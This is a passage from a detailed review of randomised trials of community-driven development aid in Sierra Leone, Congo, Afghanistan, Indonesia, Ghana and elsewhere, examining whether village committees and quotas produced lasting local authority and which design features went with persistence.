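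The outcome most relevant to authority is the balance between chiefs and elected government. GoBifo had no detectable effect on it in 2009 or 2016. The 2016 estimate is slightly negative, and its margin of error allows for at most a small shift away from the chiefs, of about 0.06 SD.

Another real-world test came in 2016, when the district councils ran a competition for 20 grants of $2,500 each. The survey supervisors explained the rules at a public meeting in every village. To enter, a village had to write a fairly technical three-page proposal, and the supervisors asked residents to nominate five people with the skills to lead the work. The survey staff then observed without taking part.

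This competition was an ideal test of whether GoBifo had left villages better at organising. Ninety-eight per cent of comparison villages entered, so GoBifo could hardly have raised the entry rate. It did not improve the quality of the proposals or the chance of winning. Across 11 measures of how villages behaved, the average effect was 0.009 SD, with a standard error of 0.057. The one clear difference was that GoBifo villages took longer to agree on their five names. The longer discussions may have been more open, but one clear difference among 11 measures may also be due to chance. There was weak evidence that chiefs in GoBifo villages were more willing to let a nominee take charge of the proposal.

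The Congolese evidence is thinner, because the researchers did not repeat the $1,000 cash test and relied mainly on interviews. They report governance results in an appendix, under five headings. Participation was 0.16 SD higher in Tuungane areas (standard error 0.09). The differences in accountability, transparency, efficiency and capture by local elites were all close to zero.

The participation result is based on two survey questions. Residents of Tuungane areas were six percentage points more likely to say they had attended a village meeting in the past six months (42% elsewhere) and two points more likely to say they had voted in the 2011 elections (92% elsewhere). Chance alone would produce one or two results that strong among 28 governance measures, and both answers are self-reported. In a 2020 paper on the same survey, Mvukiyehe and van der Windt report no evidence of an effect on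 governance.

In one exercise that observed behaviour, interviewers offered 530 residents a dollar to ask their school or clinic how much money it had taken in, and a second dollar for an accurate answer. About 80% agreed, with no clear difference between Tuungane areas and other areas.

The programme's emphasis on women also had no measurable effect on their position. The combined index of women's empowerment was 0.02 SD lower in Tuungane areas, with a standard error of 0.08. Residents there were slightly less likely to agree that women should have the same rights as men. Women held about a third of the seats on local development committees in other areas and perhaps four percentage points more in Tuungane areas. The rule requiring equal numbers of men and women made no detectable difference, although that comparison covered too few villages to rule out a moderate effect.

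Interviews in 73 villages give a more mixed picture. The villages are not a representative sample, because project staff helped pick them as examples of success and failure. Several women said they had begun to speak up in public. But women mostly held posts in committees created by aid organisations, in women's associations, or in schools and clinics, and men still made the decisions about the village itself.

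### Ebola as a test

Ebola reached Sierra Leone in 2014 and killed more than 4,000 people there. The government asked communities to pass by-laws, report suspected cases and spread information, but gave them no money for this work. A village with a working committee and a habit of meeting should have found these tasks easier.

Casey and colleagues combined 13 measures of what villages knew and did. GoBifo's overall effect was 0.042 SD with a standard error of 0.036, which is indistinguishable from zero. It made no difference to what people knew about the disease. On the four measures of action the effect was 0.090 (0.053), suggestive at best:

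- 91% of comparison villages had passed by-laws about Ebola, and GoBifo raised the share by four percentage points;
- 66% had set up an Ebola task force, and the GoBifo figure was eight points higher, within the range of chance.

None of these results remained significant after adjustment for the number of tests. The pattern across districts is also puzzling, because GoBifo had a positive effect in Bonthe (0.109 SD) but none in Bombali, which the epidemic hit harder.

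Another programme in Sierra Leone did better. Before the outbreak, it had brought residents and clinic staff together to monitor local clinics. Christensen and colleagues (2021), cited by Casey and colleagues, found that this led people to report more Ebola cases and reduced deaths among reported patients. The programme had built confidence in the clinics that the epidemic would strain, whereas GoBifo had trained villages to manage small building projects.

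### Did the researchers look too early?

Michael Woolcock, a social scientist at the World Bank, had objected to the original null results in 2013. As Casey and colleagues summarise his argument, institutions change slowly and unevenly, so four years may be too short to judge them. They might stay the same for years and then change quickly, or get worse before they improve. An evaluation at the end of a grant would miss these later changes.

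The 2016 survey was partly a response to this objection, and it partly answers it. There was no take-off in the seven additional years. The upper end of the range for the software effect is still small, at about 0.115 SD, and the effect on chiefs' authority had not appeared. If institutions improve faster in some kinds of village than in others, some of that difference should also have shown up. The team compared villages on eight characteristics, including size, exposure to the war and the strength of the chief, and found little except weaker effects in Bombali.

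Eleven years may be too short a time for a village to change. But unless believers in slow change say in advance when the improvement should appear, no follow-up could count against their theory. And someone who needs a body to have authority within a few years gains little from a theory in which that takes a generation.

Woolcock has since shifted his emphasis towards differences between programmes. In *A Learning Agenda for Community-Driven Development* (Barron, Fernandes and colleagues, 2024), he and his co-authors call for research on how results vary with design, implementation and context, rather than a single verdict on the whole approach.

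Anderson and Magruder objected on statistical grounds. They reanalysed the 2009 data with more flexible methods that were better at detecting small effects, and found improvements in several measures spread across several of the institutional hypotheses. The follow-up gives them some support. Using only the questions repeated in 2016, Casey and colleagues estimated a 2009 effect of 0.086 SD (standard error 0.030), which is clearly above zero, unlike the original 0.028. Leaving out the household interviews accounts for much of the difference between the two sets of questions. Leaders and ordinary residents may have described the same village differently, or the smaller set of questions may have favoured GoBifo by chance.

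GoBifo probably had some effect on local institutions. The disagreement is about whether the effect is zero or slightly positive. Every overall estimate, in either year, lies between 0.028 and 0.086 SD, enough to move a village from the middle to ahead of 51% to 53% of the others. Casey and colleagues doubt that effects of this size matter much in practice.

Samii compares the committees with other attempts to build institutions after wars, whereas the trials compare them with villages without a programme. He calls the approach "institutional engineering done right", citing its efficiency and relative freedom from corruption. Both judgements can be right, because a chief may still ignore a committee that has succeeded in outliving the district administration.

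Perhaps a longer or better-designed programme would have left more behind. Tuungane's second phase gave villages 36 months of meetings and training and worked with teachers and nurses as well as residents. In a companion report, Laudati, Mvukiyehe and van der Windt (2018) found more contact between residents and service providers and scattered gains in governance. But they measured these about a year after the main funding ended. Because the second phase did not choose villages by lottery, they compared villages that had looked alike beforehand, which left them with less than half of their data. The programme had also favoured places that were safe and easy to reach. The International Rescue Committee (IRC), which ran the programme, credits it with "effects on governance" in its summary without mentioning these limitations.

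In 2023, Casey and colleagues knew of only one other long-run experiment on this kind of aid, the one in Congo. No others seem to have appeared since.

### What the experts expected

Before analysing the 2016 data, the Sierra Leone team asked 126 people to predict the results. The forecasters included policymakers in Sierra Leone, staff of international agencies, professors of economics and political science, and students. Each used a slider from −0.5 to +0.5 SD to give a prediction for every hypothesis.

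The forecasters predicted the effect on infrastructure well. Their average forecast was 0.218 SD and the actual effect was 0.204, although individual guesses ranged from zero to 0.5. Their average forecast for institutions was 0.095 SD, not far above the actual 0.066, but the groups differed widely. Policymakers and students in Sierra Leone expected about 0.25 SD, nearly four times the real effect. Of the 23 professors, 11 predicted exactly zero, which was too pessimistic, as was the researchers' own forecast of 0.008. Policymakers and students in rich countries came closest, but only 39% of those policymakers completed the survey, and they may have been the keenest and best informed.

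Some of the local optimism may reflect unfamiliarity with standard deviations, since the students in Sierra Leone were undergraduates while those in rich countries were doctoral students. The team had also told a random selection of the experts the 2009 results, and those experts' forecasts for institutions were more accurate.

Almost every village entered the grants competition, with or without GoBifo, though the experts had expected only 36% of comparison villages to enter. One expert thought $2,500 was too little for most villages to bother. The experts had badly underestimated how well villages could organise without a programme to teach them.

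Casey and colleagues worry most about the optimism of policymakers in Sierra Leone, because they help decide whether such programmes continue. Their mistake about institutions does little harm if they support the programmes for the wells and drying floors, but if they are counting on the committees to change how villages are governed, they are paying for something the programme barely delivered.

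## Why did running a project not lead to wider authority?

Villagers seldom used the committees, or the rules that came with them, for anything beyond the funded projects. Researchers have suggested four main reasons: villagers may have followed the rules only to get the grant; they may already have been able to cooperate; local leaders may have kept their power or adapted to the newcomers; and outside money may have changed who took part. The trials give a fairly clear answer about cooperation, but they cannot fully separate the other three explanations.

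### Did villagers follow the rules only for the grant?

A programme that pays only if women attend meetings gives a village a reason to bring them, but that reason disappears with the last payment. Casey reports that Voss, who evaluated Indonesia's programme, called this "requirement satisfaction", in which people use the new procedures on the project but do not "embrace the principles behind them". For the behaviour to outlast the money, Casey argues, villagers would have to come to prefer the new way of deciding and have the political will to change who holds power.

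*Localizing Development* (Mansuri and Rao, 2013), a World Bank review of almost 500 studies, describes the same pattern more widely. Cash and other benefits bring people together while a project runs, but the networks tend to dissolve when the benefits stop. The exceptions were projects that linked groups to markets or taught skills, presumably because members then had their own reasons to keep meeting.

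If this explanation is right, people should follow the rules where payment depends on them and drop them elsewhere, which is roughly what happened. Under GoBifo, many more women became treasurers, but the number who spoke at the meetings about salt and batteries did not rise. In Indonesia, women made up 48% of those at project meetings. Household consumption rose on average, but households headed by women, which the programme was meant to reach, saw no detectable gain.

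This is a weak test, because the same pattern would appear if women had wanted to keep speaking and men had stopped them. A better test, which none of the trials ran, would continue the payments in some randomly chosen villages and end them in others.

### Could villages already cooperate?

A programme that teaches villages to organise adds little if they can already do so. Casey thinks this explanation is plausible because most people in the places studied already trusted their neighbours with money. Nearly every village in Sierra Leone also entered the 2016 grants competition.

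The villages may have been held back by a lack of management skill, and the competition was also an experiment on whether such skill mattered (Casey, Glennerster and colleagues, 2018, *Skill versus Voice in Local Development*). After residents had nominated five people, each nominee and the village headman took a private written test. It covered literacy, arithmetic and experience of running projects, and included working out the cost of a small cement floor. The best nominee in each village scored 75 out of 121 on average, and the headman 31. The typical top scorer was 38 and had been to school, while the typical headman was 58 and had not.

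The field supervisor then ran a lottery on a tablet in front of the whole meeting. In about a third of the villages, the lottery chose the headman to lead the bid, as was usual. In the others it chose the top scorer, and the researchers paid the travel costs for half of these top scorers to attend a one-day project management course. The supervisor wrote the leader's name on the form and handed it over, but the village could ignore the choice. Half the villages in each group had been through GoBifo, so the researchers could compare years of training in inclusive decisions with a few hours spent finding a capable person.

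| What the village received | Effect on quality of proposal (SD) | Standard error | Cost per village |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top scorer named as leader | 0.397 | 0.164 | $231 |
| Management course, in addition | 0.339 | 0.133 | $68 |
| GoBifo, with the headman as leader | 0.061 | 0.181 | $5,325 |

The GoBifo cost covers facilitation and management in the first phase but not the grants. Naming the top scorer also raised a village's chance of winning by 10 percentage points, in a contest that about 9% of entrants won. This second result is fragile, because it falls to 6.7 points, with a standard error of 4.4, in an analysis that separates out the effect of the course.

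Casey and colleagues also estimate a much larger gain, about one standard deviation, in villages that actually handed over control. They divide 0.397 by 0.35 because naming the top scorer reduced the share of villages where the chief or his circle chose the project by 35 percentage points. This calculation assumes that the announcement worked only by changing who chose the project, but the researchers acknowledge that it also told the village who was best qualified.

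The GoBifo estimate is imprecise enough that the true effect could be as high as about 0.42 SD, which would match the gain from naming a skilled leader. Other evidence makes a hidden benefit of that size unlikely. Nominees in GoBifo villages scored 45 on the test, compared with 44 elsewhere, so years of running projects had not produced more capable managers or made villages better at spotting them. The GoBifo villages' proposals were also no more likely to mention inclusion or the village development committee.

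The experiment suggests that villages lacked skills and money more than willingness to cooperate. It is weaker evidence about authority, because a written application rewards literacy and winning a grant is very different from constraining a chief. The cheap alternative of searching for skilled residents also depends on schooling that someone else has paid for. When GoBifo began, only 15% of adults in the study area had finished primary school, so a search then would have found far fewer skilled people.

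This explanation also does not cover the exclusion of women, a real problem that the programmes failed to solve. Choosing leaders by test did not solve it either. Women made up 24% of the nominees, both with and without GoBifo, but only about 5% of the top scorers.

Casey suggests that villages may also have lacked connections to outsiders with money or influence. Only 6% of the comparison group in Sudan had contacted an influential person about a community problem in the previous three years, and only 5% in Congo had lobbied the government or a charity. Programmes that concentrate on relations among neighbours do little to build these connections.

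### Did people in power stay in power?

A new committee makes decisions that somebody else used to make. Chiefs, officials and party networks might block it, take it over, ignore it, or quietly move their effort and money elsewhere.

In the Sierra Leone competition, the headman or other traditional leaders chose the project in 80% of villages where the lottery named the headman and 45% of those where it named the top scorer. Many chiefs therefore gave way to a public request that nobody could enforce, though many did not. Where the lottery named the top scorer, traditional leaders chose the project in 37% of villages that had been through GoBifo and 55% of the others. GoBifo may have made chiefs slightly more willing to step aside when an outsider publicly asked them to, but it made no detectable difference to who wrote the proposal or drew up the budget.

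In the Afghan food-aid experiment, two sets of leaders seem to have interfered with each other. Where the elected council had no explicit mandate, more food went missing and fewer people took part in the distribution than in villages with no council. Casey links this to theories in which rival authorities without clear limits each take a share.

In Burundi, the more common problem was that health committees were ignored. Burundian law requires every publicly funded health centre to have an elected committee that helps to manage it. Falisse and Nkengurutse (2021) studied 251 of these committees in *Citizens Committees and Local Elites*. At the start, the committees had little say and many members did not understand their role. At the last election, about 7% had fewer candidates than seats.

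Aid organisations and the health ministry tried two remedies. They gave committees two days of training with follow-up sessions, and they arranged for 42 of the trained committees to meet ten local leaders whom the members had picked as potentially useful allies. A randomly chosen third of the committees received neither for a year. Training made the committees better organised but no more influential. The meetings may have given committees slightly more say, but the gain was not statistically significant after adjusting for the number of tests. Even after the meetings, committee presidents took an active part in only about 18% of the decisions at their health centres.

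The members had not felt able to invite the leaders themselves, so programme staff sent the invitations. Six months later, only two committees had organised another meeting. One head nurse said that the staff and the committee disagreed about who controlled the money and drugs, "so we gave up on it". In the few committees that worked well, members said they no longer needed formal meetings because they could talk to the leaders informally.

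Falisse and Nkengurutse call the committees a "façade" and argue that local politicians would have tried to capture them if they had thought them worth capturing. Committee members were better educated than most Burundians, and nearly every committee had members who also sat on school, water or charity committees. But members needed a local politician or a church leader even to address a public meeting. The legal mandate ensured that the committees existed but did very little for their authority. Burundi's politics were unusually hierarchical, so committees elsewhere may fare better.

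Ghana is a different setting, with peaceful villages and working local government. *How Political Insiders Lose Out When International Aid Underperforms* (Baldwin, Karlan and colleagues, 2020) covers a five-year study of 194 villages there. The Hunger Project, an international charity, trained local leaders, set up new councils, and helped villages build centres with clinics, rural banks and food stores. Villagers had to contribute a good deal of money or labour. The researchers used a lottery to choose 51 of 97 pairs of villages for the programme, but only 28 of the 51 went ahead.

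The "insiders" in the title are households that supported Ghana's ruling party. The table shows the estimated effects for villages that took up the programme, with standard errors in brackets.

| Outcome | Ruling-party supporters | Other households |
|---|---|---|
| Participation in village affairs (SD) | +0.40 (0.17) | −0.09 (0.12) |
| Rating of the village chief's accountability (SD) | +0.32 (0.13) | +0.21 (0.12) |
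| Gifts of money and labour to other local projects (cedis) | −26.7 (15.9) | −7.2 (6.1) |
| Overall well-being (SD) | −0.43 (0.19) | −0.13 (0.16) |

Unlike GoBifo, this programme seemed to spread participation into existing institutions, at least among people with a party connection to the government. More candidates stood for the district assembly in areas where the ruling party was strong. But this did not increase public investment. Local government became less likely to fund projects in the sectors the charity covered, such as health and water, and more likely to fund others, such as roads and schools. Baldwin and colleagues conclude that government supporters expected too much of the programme and moved effort into it from activities that had worked better.

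The evidence that supporters' well-being fell is weaker than the headline result suggests. The researchers did not specify the index in advance, and their result for supporters is based on 690 households. The gap between supporters and others is 0.30 SD, only slightly larger than its standard error if the two estimates are independent. The estimated fall in supporters' gifts is larger than the 22 cedis that similar households in comparison villages gave on average, which suggests the estimate is rough. Supporters may have redirected the money, much as GoBifo villages sent fewer proposals to other donors.

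In these cases, local leaders could keep their position without fighting off reform because the new bodies had little that the leaders needed. Villagers in Ghana rated their chiefs more highly after the programme.

### Does outside money change who takes part?

Mansuri and Rao find that people who take part in civic activities tend to be richer, better educated and better connected than those who do not, and are more likely to be male. A large grant can make this worse by attracting people who would have ignored a poorer organisation.

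Mary Kay Gugerty and Michael Kremer tested the idea in a randomised trial of women's groups in western Kenya, published in 2008. The groups had formed without the donor, and many of their members were poor older women. Outside funding did little to strengthen the groups as organisations, but younger and better-educated women joined, and men and better-educated women moved into leadership positions. The disadvantaged women whom the donor wanted to help lost influence.

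The Kenyan groups illustrate Mansuri and Rao's distinction between "organic" and "induced" participation. Organic participation comes from people who organise themselves, often against a government or employer, as in the American civil rights movement. Its leaders are usually committed to a cause and willing to make personal sacrifices. Induced participation is promoted by a government or donor in many communities at once, through budgets, targets and salaried staff. Officials then have to build bodies meant to check officials, which may be against their own interests.

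Government-run participation can grow out of a citizens' movement. Participatory budgeting in Porto Alegre, Brazil, began when a party with roots in such a movement won the mayor's office and opened the city's budget to public assemblies. By 2000 the assemblies drew more than 14,000 people. A village development committee usually has no such movement behind it. If residents expect the project to end in three years, they have more reason to get what they can from it than to confront a powerful neighbour.

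Participation also takes time. Casey compares it to a tax, since somebody has to attend meetings to choose, plan, budget for and supervise each project, on top of the labour and money villages must contribute. Quotas for the poorest make the tax regressive, because they require extra hours from the people least able to spare them. People may also get worse at the task as they tire. In an Indonesian experiment where residents ranked their neighbours by poverty, the rankings became less accurate as the meeting went on.

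A village that goes back to letting the chief decide may therefore be making a sensible choice about small matters. But people also value taking part. In another Indonesian experiment, villagers who chose projects by direct vote were much more satisfied than those whose representatives chose at a meeting, although the projects were largely the same. Casey doubts that anyone can calculate the ideal amount of participation, but asks designers to at least account for the burden it places on people.

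The Kenyan result may not apply to village committees. GoBifo and Tuungane created new committees, so richer people had no existing members to displace. The trials also found little sign that the programmes had increased capture by elites.

### Committees in name only

Donors can easily check whether a committee exists, has a woman signatory and keeps attendance records, but it is much harder to check whether anyone takes it seriously. Lant Pritchett, Michael Woolcock and Matt Andrews argue that this encourages organisations to copy the outward form of successful institutions without acquiring their abilities, which they call "isomorphic mimicry". Copying the form can keep donors paying and hide the fact that the organisation does not work.

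Donors copy too. Mansuri and Rao report that World Bank project plans for very different countries often contained passages cut and pasted from one another.

In 2016, GoBifo villages were still more likely than others to have a committee, but no more likely to have a village development plan, which was one of the main things a committee was for. Casey and colleagues compare committees that exist but do not function to "zombies". They considered whether a dormant committee might revive when a village needed it, but found no convincing evidence of this in either the grants competition or the Ebola epidemic.

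Mimicry describes the outcome better than it explains it, since a village might keep a committee in name only for different reasons. The village might want to please a donor, the chief might still decide everything, or nobody might have time for meetings.

### Which explanations can the trials separate?

Cooperation and inclusion probably need different explanations. Villages already cooperated fairly well, but women gained little influence outside the projects.

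Lost incentives and entrenched power both predict that women's gains would not extend beyond the project. If chiefs were the main obstacle, GoBifo should have had larger effects in villages with weak chiefs, but the 2016 survey found little sign of this. That counts slightly against the power explanation, although comparisons between subgroups of the 236 villages can easily miss a moderate difference. Either explanation could account for the Burundian leaders who stayed away, since nobody paid them to come and they had little to gain from the committees.

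The effect of money on who takes part is even harder to isolate, because the main village trials tested the grant, the committee and the outside staff together. Comparing villages that received only the grant with villages that received all three would show what the committee and staff add. Casey has called for trials that vary the amount of facilitation within a single programme, which would partly separate these effects.

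## Which design features went with persistence?

The village trials only partly show which features a new body should copy. Two of the seven programmes in Casey's review have a controlled follow-up from years after the launch. Mvukiyehe and van der Windt point out that researchers collected most of the other evidence while a programme was running or shortly afterwards. King and Samii's *Fast-Track Institution Building in Conflict-Affected Countries?* brought together the trials in Afghanistan, Congo, Liberia and Sierra Leone to judge whether outsiders can build institutions quickly, and concluded that the programmes were far from "proven impact" interventions.

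Two follow-ups are too few to show which design features caused persistence. Sierra Leone's programme had far more facilitation than Congo's, a government agency in charge, and staff who stayed for years. Any of these might explain why its committees kept some of their lead, but so might differences between the two countries. When a feature is said to have "predicted" survival, this usually means only that the two occurred together.

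This section grades the evidence on each feature as randomised, a comparison across programmes, or a single case. Evidence is randomised if a lottery decided which places got the feature while the rest of the programme stayed the same. It is a comparison across programmes if places with and without the feature fared differently but also differed in other ways. It is a single case if it rests on what happened in one place. Most of the randomised evidence measures only how well a body did its job at the time, and a body can do well for a year and then lose its authority. Among the features of village committees, only Congo's rule requiring equal numbers of men and women was both tested by lottery and followed up years after the funding ended, and it made no detectable difference.

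### A clear mandate

The Afghan food-aid experiment is a rare test of whether a new council can take on a job that nobody created it to do. Half of the 500 villages in the trial had elected their councils by early 2008. Between June and October 2011, the team behind *Do Elected Councils Improve Governance?* organised a distribution of wheat, on average 1,100 kg per village, or enough to feed about a sixth of the households for half a month. Councils had no special training in this work. The distribution had three steps:

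1. An agent called a meeting of local leaders, told them how much wheat was coming and asked for a list of recipients.
2. Three days later, contractors delivered the wheat and collected the list. Nobody watched the leaders hand the wheat out.
3. Ten days after the delivery, interviewers arrived unannounced and asked households who had received what.

The lottery decided whom the agent invited to the first meeting. In 125 of the villages with councils, the agent put the council in charge. In the other 125, the agent invited the village's leaders, so the council and the customary leaders both had some claim to be in charge. In half of the villages without councils, the agent asked for prominent women as well as the customary leaders.

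The table compares each group with villages that had no council and where customary leaders alone handled the wheat. Effects are in standard deviations (SD), and a positive number means better governance, such as less embezzlement.

| Outcome | Council put in charge | Council exists, nobody named | No council, women invited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheat went to needy households (measured need) | 0.078 | 0.042 | 0.034 |
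| Wheat went to needy households (villagers' opinions) | −0.003 | −0.002 | −0.013 |
| Embezzlement | 0.008 | −0.096 | −0.104 |
| Nepotism | −0.002 | −0.027 | −0.025 |
| Villagers' participation | 0.046 | −0.066 | −0.015 |

Only the first figure, 0.078, is clearly different from zero. Councils in charge found slightly needier households, judged by measures such as assets, widowhood and disability. The paper concludes that councils improve governance only with a clear mandate, which is a little stronger than the evidence supports. The targeting estimate for councils without a mandate is also positive, and chance alone would produce a gap as large as that between 0.078 and 0.042 about one time in five.

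The harm from overlapping mandates is a more distinctive finding, though the estimates of −0.096 and −0.066 are significant only at the 10% level. Where nobody had named the council, 12.5% of residents said leaders had kept some of the wheat, compared with 8.7% in villages without a council. The gap between what the list promised a household and what it received grew by about 3 kg. The share of residents who said villagers had chosen the recipients or been consulted fell from 27% to 17%.

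Field interviewers reported that both sets of leaders felt entitled to some of the wheat as a fee, which fits the idea that rival authorities each take a share. The attendance figures give this idea less support. About eight men came to the first meeting in every group, and even in the villages with no named manager, 67% of them were council members, compared with 90% where the council was in charge. The two groups therefore differed less in who attended than in whether anyone knew who was responsible.

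Where there was no council, inviting women was also associated with more embezzlement. The researchers suggest that leaders mostly brought their own female relatives, which added elite households to the process without adding a check on them.

This experiment bears indirectly on persistence. Three and a half years after the elections, the councils could still do a job competently when someone gave them one. But an outsider gave them the mandate on the day, and the experiment didn't test how long a mandate lasts. Surveys in the same villages give some evidence of what happens when a council's work ends. In 2009, while the councils were managing projects, residents of council villages rated local governance about the same as residents elsewhere did (0.012 SD higher). By 2011, with the projects finished and the councils' role unclear, they rated it 0.073 SD lower, and the share of men satisfied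 with their leaders was almost seven percentage points lower. The men may have become readier to complain, but that would not easily explain the missing wheat.

### The power to check and punish

Indonesia's village programme gave each village a grant, and many villages used it to surface a dirt road with sand, rock and gravel. In *Monitoring Corruption*, Olken (2007) compared inspection by higher authorities with pressure from neighbours as ways to stop theft on 608 of these roads on Java.

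To measure theft, engineers dug samples out of each finished road and estimated the materials in it, while other staff asked local suppliers about prices and villagers about wages. Missing spending was the gap between the cost estimated this way and the cost in the village's own accounts. Some gravel always washes away or gets wasted, so the team also built test roads to adjust for normal losses, so that an honestly built road would show about zero missing spending. Missing spending averaged 24%.

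The inspection test used a lottery to pick areas where officials told every village before building began that the government's audit agency would check its project. Raising the chance of an audit from the usual 4% or so to 100% cut missing spending by about eight percentage points. Prosecutions were rare, and the auditors mostly found faulty paperwork rather than proof of theft. But they read their findings aloud at an open village meeting, and officials they caught stealing often had to return the money in public. Nearly a fifth of spending was still missing in the audited villages, and project officials there gave more jobs to their own relatives, perhaps because that was harder to punish.

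To test pressure from neighbours, the researchers handed out hundreds of invitations to the meetings at which project leaders explained their spending. Attendance rose by about 40%, and villagers discussed corruption more openly, but total missing spending did not measurably fall. The meetings already had a strong formal sanction, because the project team received its next instalment only if the meeting approved its accounts. But only 30 to 50 of about 2,500 adults usually came, and most of them belonged to the village elite.

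The invitations did reduce theft from one item, wages. Labourers know whether they have been paid and have a reason to object, whereas nobody in particular loses when a road has too little gravel. Materials made up about three-quarters of the cost, so total theft barely changed. The team also sent anonymous comment forms to some villages. These reduced theft only where schools distributed them, so that the village government couldn't steer them to its friends.

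The audits worked because an agency outside the village could make its findings public and force repayment. Casey concludes that some functions, such as the coercion that limits corruption, are better left to higher tiers of government. Olken studied each road only once, while the threat of an audit was fresh, so it is unknown whether officials would have stayed more honest after the audits stopped, and the design gave them no reason to.

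Casey also describes two school experiments that suggest oversight bodies do better with power over a particular decision. In Kenya, researchers trained parents on school committees to interview, hire and monitor contract teachers. Nepotism in hiring fell and children learned more. In India, a programme gave parents information and simple learning tests to encourage them to oversee schools, but learning did not improve. Both experiments were randomised trials, but the comparison between them is not randomised, and the two school systems differ in many other ways.

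### Rules about who takes part

Van der Windt, Humphreys and Sanchez de la Sierra (2018), in *Gender quotas in development programming*, compared Congolese committees required to have equal numbers of men and women with committees excused from the rule by lottery. They found no evidence that the rule empowered women, whether in the projects that all 661 villages chose, in how 105 of them made decisions in a later project, or in residents' attitudes in 200 of them. Their possible explanations include that the programme engaged people too little, was too short and gave the committees little real responsibility.

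However, the lottery tested only a moderate increase in women's representation. According to Casey, the rule raised women's share of committee seats from 31% to 47%, so the test cannot show what a quota does where women have no seats. Van der Windt, in *Can Development Aid Empower Women?*, compared communities with and without the whole programme and found only weak evidence that it influenced women's role.

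Afghanistan is closer to a quota starting from nothing. *Empowering Women through Development Aid*, a 2013 article by the team that ran the food-aid experiment, reports that partway through the trial the programme had increased women's mobility and income generation, but had not changed family decision-making or general attitudes to women's role. Casey sees little evidence in the final survey that more women were working, so some of the early gain may have faded. Because every village in the programme had the quota, the trial cannot separate the quota's effect from the effects of the grant and the elections.

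A lottery decided how Afghan villages chose their projects. Some voted by secret ballot, and others held a consultation meeting and left the final decision to the council. Casey reports that voting reduced elite men's influence over the type of project and moved projects further from the headman's house. It made no difference to how fast villages built the projects or how much households gained. People in the voting villages had a more favourable view of local politics at first, but the difference was gone by the final survey.

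The most hopeful evidence on quotas comes from India, where the quotas were not part of an aid programme. A constitutional amendment that took effect in 1993 reserves at least a third of village council seats, and a third of council leaderships, for women. The reserved places rotate, so a seat reserved at one election may be open to everybody at the next. States choose the places more or less at random, so researchers can measure the effects that remain after a quota ends.

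Lori Beaman and her colleagues reported in 2009 that, after about ten years of reserving some council leadership posts for women in West Bengal, women were more likely to stand for and win open seats in villages that had repeatedly had a woman as council leader. Rikhil Bhavnani found in a study of Mumbai's city council, also from 2009, that a woman was about five times as likely to win an open ward if it had been reserved for women at the previous election. Women's usual chance of winning an open ward was low, and most winners in the previously reserved wards were still men. Still, the rule had changed behaviour in places where it no longer applied, which the trials of village committees almost never found.

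Indian quotas had lasting effects, while Congolese quotas did not. Casey notes that the Indian rules changed existing power relations more and gave women control over substantial sums of public money. Bhavnani's evidence suggests that parties learned that women could win, and that some women who had won reserved seats went on to win open ones. A Congolese committee had $3,000 to spend and no next election worth contesting. The Indian sponsor also never left. The amendment remains in force, and any open seat may be reserved again, so the Indian case shows what lasts when a quota lapses in one place but the law behind it remains.

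### Buildings and procedures

In both Sierra Leone and Congo, the infrastructure that villages built lasted longer than the practices they were supposed to adopt. The 2016 Sierra Leone survey found working drying floors, where farmers spread out grain, in 18% of comparison villages and nearly twice that share of GoBifo villages. Grain stores were nearly three times as common in GoBifo villages. Of the 29 favourable signs of infrastructure and economic activity that Casey and colleagues counted, the median GoBifo village had 12 and the median comparison village had 10, so the gains were not limited to a few very successful villages.

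The committees may not explain why Sierra Leone's facilities lasted. Casey points out that the Kenyan wells often broke down within ten years despite efforts to set up village committees to look after them. Sierra Leone's facilities may have lasted because they were simple and, like a cement floor, needed no spare parts.

This pattern holds in two countries, but nobody randomly assigned villages to receive a building or a procedure. At most, the comparison suggests that a procedure may be more likely to last if it is attached to something people use every week for their own reasons.

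### Staff, training and money

Grants varied widely across programmes, from about $1 per person a year in the first phase in Congo to nearly $8 in the Philippines and Sudan. Sierra Leone had the most facilitation. It spent 47% of its total budget on grants and 30% on training and other capacity building, so each dollar that villages received came with about 63 cents of capacity building.

The programmes with the most money or training were not the most successful at changing how villages make decisions. Sierra Leone had the most facilitation, Sudan had some of the largest grants, and Congo had little of either, but researchers who observed villagers' behaviour found no effect in any of the three. The only clearly positive result came from Liberia. With so few programmes, differences between countries could still make a moderate benefit from spending more hard to detect.

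Only Sierra Leone's programme left a lead in surviving committees that researchers could detect years later. Heavier facilitation therefore went with longer survival, but this compares only two programmes. Congo's second round of grants weakens the case that money alone made the difference. It brought spending to about $4 per person a year, close to Sierra Leone's level, and came with more intensive facilitation, yet Laudati and colleagues found no lead in committees afterwards.

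The effect of continued support is even harder to judge. GoBifo did not assign its later grants at random, so we can't tell whether the grants kept committees going or went to villages whose committees were already working well.

In Afghanistan, the promise of future money did little to keep the rules going. Villages were supposed to hold new council elections every four years to qualify for another grant, but they had no firm guarantee of getting one. All the study villages had elected their councils by early 2008, but by the end of 2012 the researchers had no information about a re-election in any of them. *Do Elected Councils Improve Governance?* reports that villagers saw the programme as a one-off. The election requirement was weak because villagers did not expect another grant.

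Evidence from Uganda at first seemed to show that modest, well-designed support could have lasting effects. In a trial of 50 rural clinics, local organisations gave residents information about their clinic's performance and brought them together with its staff to agree on improvements. A year later, more people were using the clinics and fewer young children were dying. A follow-up found that the gains lasted for years, while a cheaper version that encouraged participation without the information had much smaller effects. Casey takes this as a sign that results depend heavily on the resources invested.

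Pia Raffler, Daniel Posner and Doug Parkerson later tested a similar programme in 376 Ugandan health centres. Patients were somewhat more satisfied and treatment was slightly better, but people did not use the centres more and child deaths did not fall. The researchers also found no evidence that residents had monitored staff more closely. The larger trial deserves more weight on whether the approach works in general, because very large effects found in small trials are often overestimates. The original clinics may still have improved as much as the first team measured. But a designer who copied the Ugandan model because of the first trial alone, even though it was excellent and had a long-run follow-up, would probably have been disappointed.

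### A place in the law

Indonesia's programme is the usual example of a village scheme that became a permanent part of the state. It reached every rural subdistrict within a decade, and a typical grant more than doubled what a village government normally spent in a year. In 2014 Indonesia passed a Village Law that adopted much of the programme's approach, so the money and the village meetings no longer depended on a World Bank loan. The law entitled villages to a regular transfer from the national budget and made the meetings part of how they plan their spending.

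The law may have been a result of the programme's strength as much as a cause of its survival. By 2014 the scheme was nationwide, ministries had run it for years, and millions of voters had seen it produce a road or a well. A law for a weaker programme would have been harder to pass. The law also secured the meetings but not their power over local officials, and the road experiment had already shown that well-attended meetings could do little about theft.

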